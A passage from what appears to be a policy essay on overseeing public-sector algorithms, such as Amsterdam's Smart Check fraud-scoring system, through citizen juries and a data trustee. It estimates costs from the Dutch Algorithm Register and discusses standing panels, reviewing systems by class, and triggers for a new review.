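The 75% rule leaves a gap as well. A jury of 20 needs 15 votes to accept or reject a program. If 12 members want to reject it and eight want to accept it, the jury makes no recommendation, and the outcome depends on the law. The program can't go ahead if the office needs the jury's consent, but it can if the office may proceed unless the jury objects, even though most jurors opposed it. Requiring consent is safer for a program that can interrupt someone's income.

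### A jury that directs a trustee

A citizen jury disbands after its verdict and has nobody to enforce it. A trustee can enforce terms but may have little idea what residents want. If the two worked together, the jury would say what the data may be used for and on what conditions, and the trustee would turn this into a permission, check that the office kept to it and withdraw it if necessary.

An ordinary fiduciary duty would not require a trustee to follow the jury. A trustee could put the interests of people and society first, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) calls for, and still decide that the jury had misjudged those interests. In the London plan, the trustees also kept the final decision.

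The law that created the trust would have to limit the trustee's powers. It could let the trustee permit a use of welfare data only within the terms of a current jury verdict, and make any other permission void. Releasing data without a verdict would then be a breach of trust, even if the trustee meant well. Claimants and a public advocate would need the right to sue, and a court would need the power to stop the program during the case. The law would also have to bind the welfare office, which already holds the files and could otherwise ignore both the jury and the trust.

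The duty needs two exceptions. A trustee should refuse an instruction that would break the law, such as one to score applicants by nationality, and ask a court to rule. The elected council should also be able to overrule a jury, in a public vote and with published reasons. Otherwise, 20 unelected residents could block a policy the city had voted for. The jury's verdict would then not be fully binding, but officials could not set it aside quietly. The council's vote would fit easily into the approval stage that Green proposes.

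### The price of a jury for every system

Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*, another chapter of the OECD's study, puts the average cost of a citizen jury at €66,579, based on data collected up to 2020. Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* gives a range of £60,000 to £200,000, far more than the £15,000 to £20,000 in Involve's general guide to the method. Larger assemblies cost more. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that Petaluma, California, held one over five weekends for $450,000. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000, but private money and donated staff time brought the total value close to $500,000.

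The Dutch government's Algorithm Register contained 1,450 descriptions of algorithms on 5 June 2026, 69 of them published by Amsterdam (*Dashboard*, 2026). The table multiplies both numbers by the OECD's average cost and its average of 4.1 meeting days.

| Systems reviewed | Juries | Cost | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry in the register | 1,450 | €96.5 million | 5,945 |
| The riskiest tenth | 145 | €9.7 million | 595 |
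| Every Amsterdam entry | 69 | €4.6 million | 283 |
| Amsterdam's riskiest tenth | 7 | €0.5 million | 29 |

A jury for every entry would cost £290 million at the top of Involve's range, and juries for only the riskiest tenth would cost £29 million. Recruiting jurors might be harder than funding the juries. With 20 members each, 1,450 juries would need 29,000 jurors. If organisers sent 10,000 invitations per jury, as a civic lottery typically does, Amsterdam's 69 juries would require 690,000 invitations in a city of under a million people.

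A citizen jury is cheap for a fraud-scoring system like Amsterdam's Smart Check. It would have added about 13% to what the city spent on the system, and the city had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The algorithm register also lists software that blacks out names in documents before a council publishes them, and a jury at the same price would be far too expensive for that.

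The number of systems is uncertain. In October 2024, the Dutch audit office found that the national government was using or testing 433 AI systems but had registered only 5% of them (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). The register grew by 416 descriptions between July 2025 and June 2026, although some probably describe old systems that officials were late to register. A jury for each of those 416 would have cost nearly €28 million.

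Someone would also have to pick the riskiest tenth. The register lists 41 entries as high-risk AI systems, 653 as impactful algorithms and 757 as other algorithms. A tenth would take in all 41 high-risk systems and 104 of the impactful algorithms. The choice of those 104 matters because Smart Check was listed as an impactful algorithm, so a rule that gave juries only to high-risk systems would have missed it.

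### A verdict takes months

*Before the assembly*, a guide by DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, allows at least two months to secure a commitment from the authorities and design the process, and up to two more for the lottery. The average jury then meets over five weeks, so on this schedule a verdict takes about five months. But Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, found that about half of the processes with known preparation times took less than 12 weeks to prepare, though almost all took at least five weeks.

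Smart Check's live pilot lasted three months. If the city had called for a jury on the first day and followed DemNext's timetable, the organisers would still have been recruiting when the pilot ended. An office that retrains its program every quarter would replace the version under review at least once before the jury reported. A jury can therefore set rules that later versions must meet, but it cannot approve each version.

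### Standing juries

A standing jury avoids the months of preparation, and Česnulaitytė expects each panel to cost less when the institution is permanent. Toronto has tried one for urban planning. From 2015 to 2017, 28 randomly selected residents trained for four days and then held 11 full-day meetings, after which the city drew a new group. A similar panel in Amsterdam that reviewed one system per meeting would need more than 12 years to review all 69 systems, but it could cover the seven riskiest in a single term. However, one day is little time to review a fraud score, and if each system took four days, the panel would finish only two in a term.

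Like Aytac's boards, a standing panel gives lobbyists time to get to know its members. Such a panel is also easy to abolish. Madrid set up a permanent panel of 49 residents in 2019 and scrapped it after the city government changed. A panel that might embarrass a welfare office would need a law to protect it.

The German-speaking region of Belgium has a more promising arrangement. According to Česnulaitytė, a permanent group of 24 residents chooses subjects and calls separate citizens' panels on them. For algorithms, the permanent group could read audits and complaints throughout the year and call a full jury for the few systems that need one. This would be cheaper to run than the permanent citizens' assembly that Data Justice Lab has suggested to scrutinise automated decisions in the public sector, and harder to lobby because the jurors would change each time.

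Software might also make it cheaper to hear from many people. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer that conducted more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored other participants' experiences on screen considered the decisions more legitimate, even though every decision went against their wishes. A jury could use such interviews to hear from hundreds of claimants. But the experiment measured whether people accepted the decisions, not whether the decisions were good, so a welfare office could use the same tool to make a bad program seem more acceptable.

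### Reviewing systems by class

Another answer is to review similar systems together, as Kyi and colleagues would, grouping them by purpose. One jury could set terms for all programs that score benefit claims, and another for those that read licence plates. If 20 groups covered every system that mattered, a jury for each would cost about €1.3 million in total nationwide, at the OECD's average cost per jury.

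Grouping algorithms saves more when they are more alike. The Dutch tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms, according to a parliamentary paper on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. It had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together, and published 35 entries, so grouping within one organisation saved little. It should save more across hundreds of municipalities that use similar software for the same tasks.

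A jury that gives one verdict on a whole class of algorithms can also miss faults in individual ones. Smart Check's two models had the same purpose and were trained on the same files, but they were biased against opposite groups. A jury could decide for the whole class which data the programs may not use, how large a gap between groups is tolerable and whether payments continue during an investigation. Auditors would have to test each city's program, and each new version, against those rules.

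### Triggers for a new review

Kyi and colleagues would call a new assembly after any change in technology or regulation. For a welfare office this would mean either endless juries or, more likely, none, because officials would decide that no change was big enough. Specific triggers would work better:

- the office wants to use a new source of data
- a score that led to a phone call will now lead to a stopped payment
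- the gap in wrongful flags between two groups exceeds the jury's limit
- applicants win more than an agreed share of appeals

The triggers based on error rates will sometimes go off by chance. Eight comparisons a month at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a closer audit, during which the trustee can suspend the program. A new jury should meet only if the auditor confirms the problem and the existing verdict does not settle what to do.

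The law should require error counts and appeal results to go straight to the trustee, rather than leave it to the welfare office to report problems. Amsterdam last edited Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, almost two years after shelving the program. The entry lists the program as out of use, but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and better than staff at picking cases. A trustee who relied on that description would have had no reason to call a jury.
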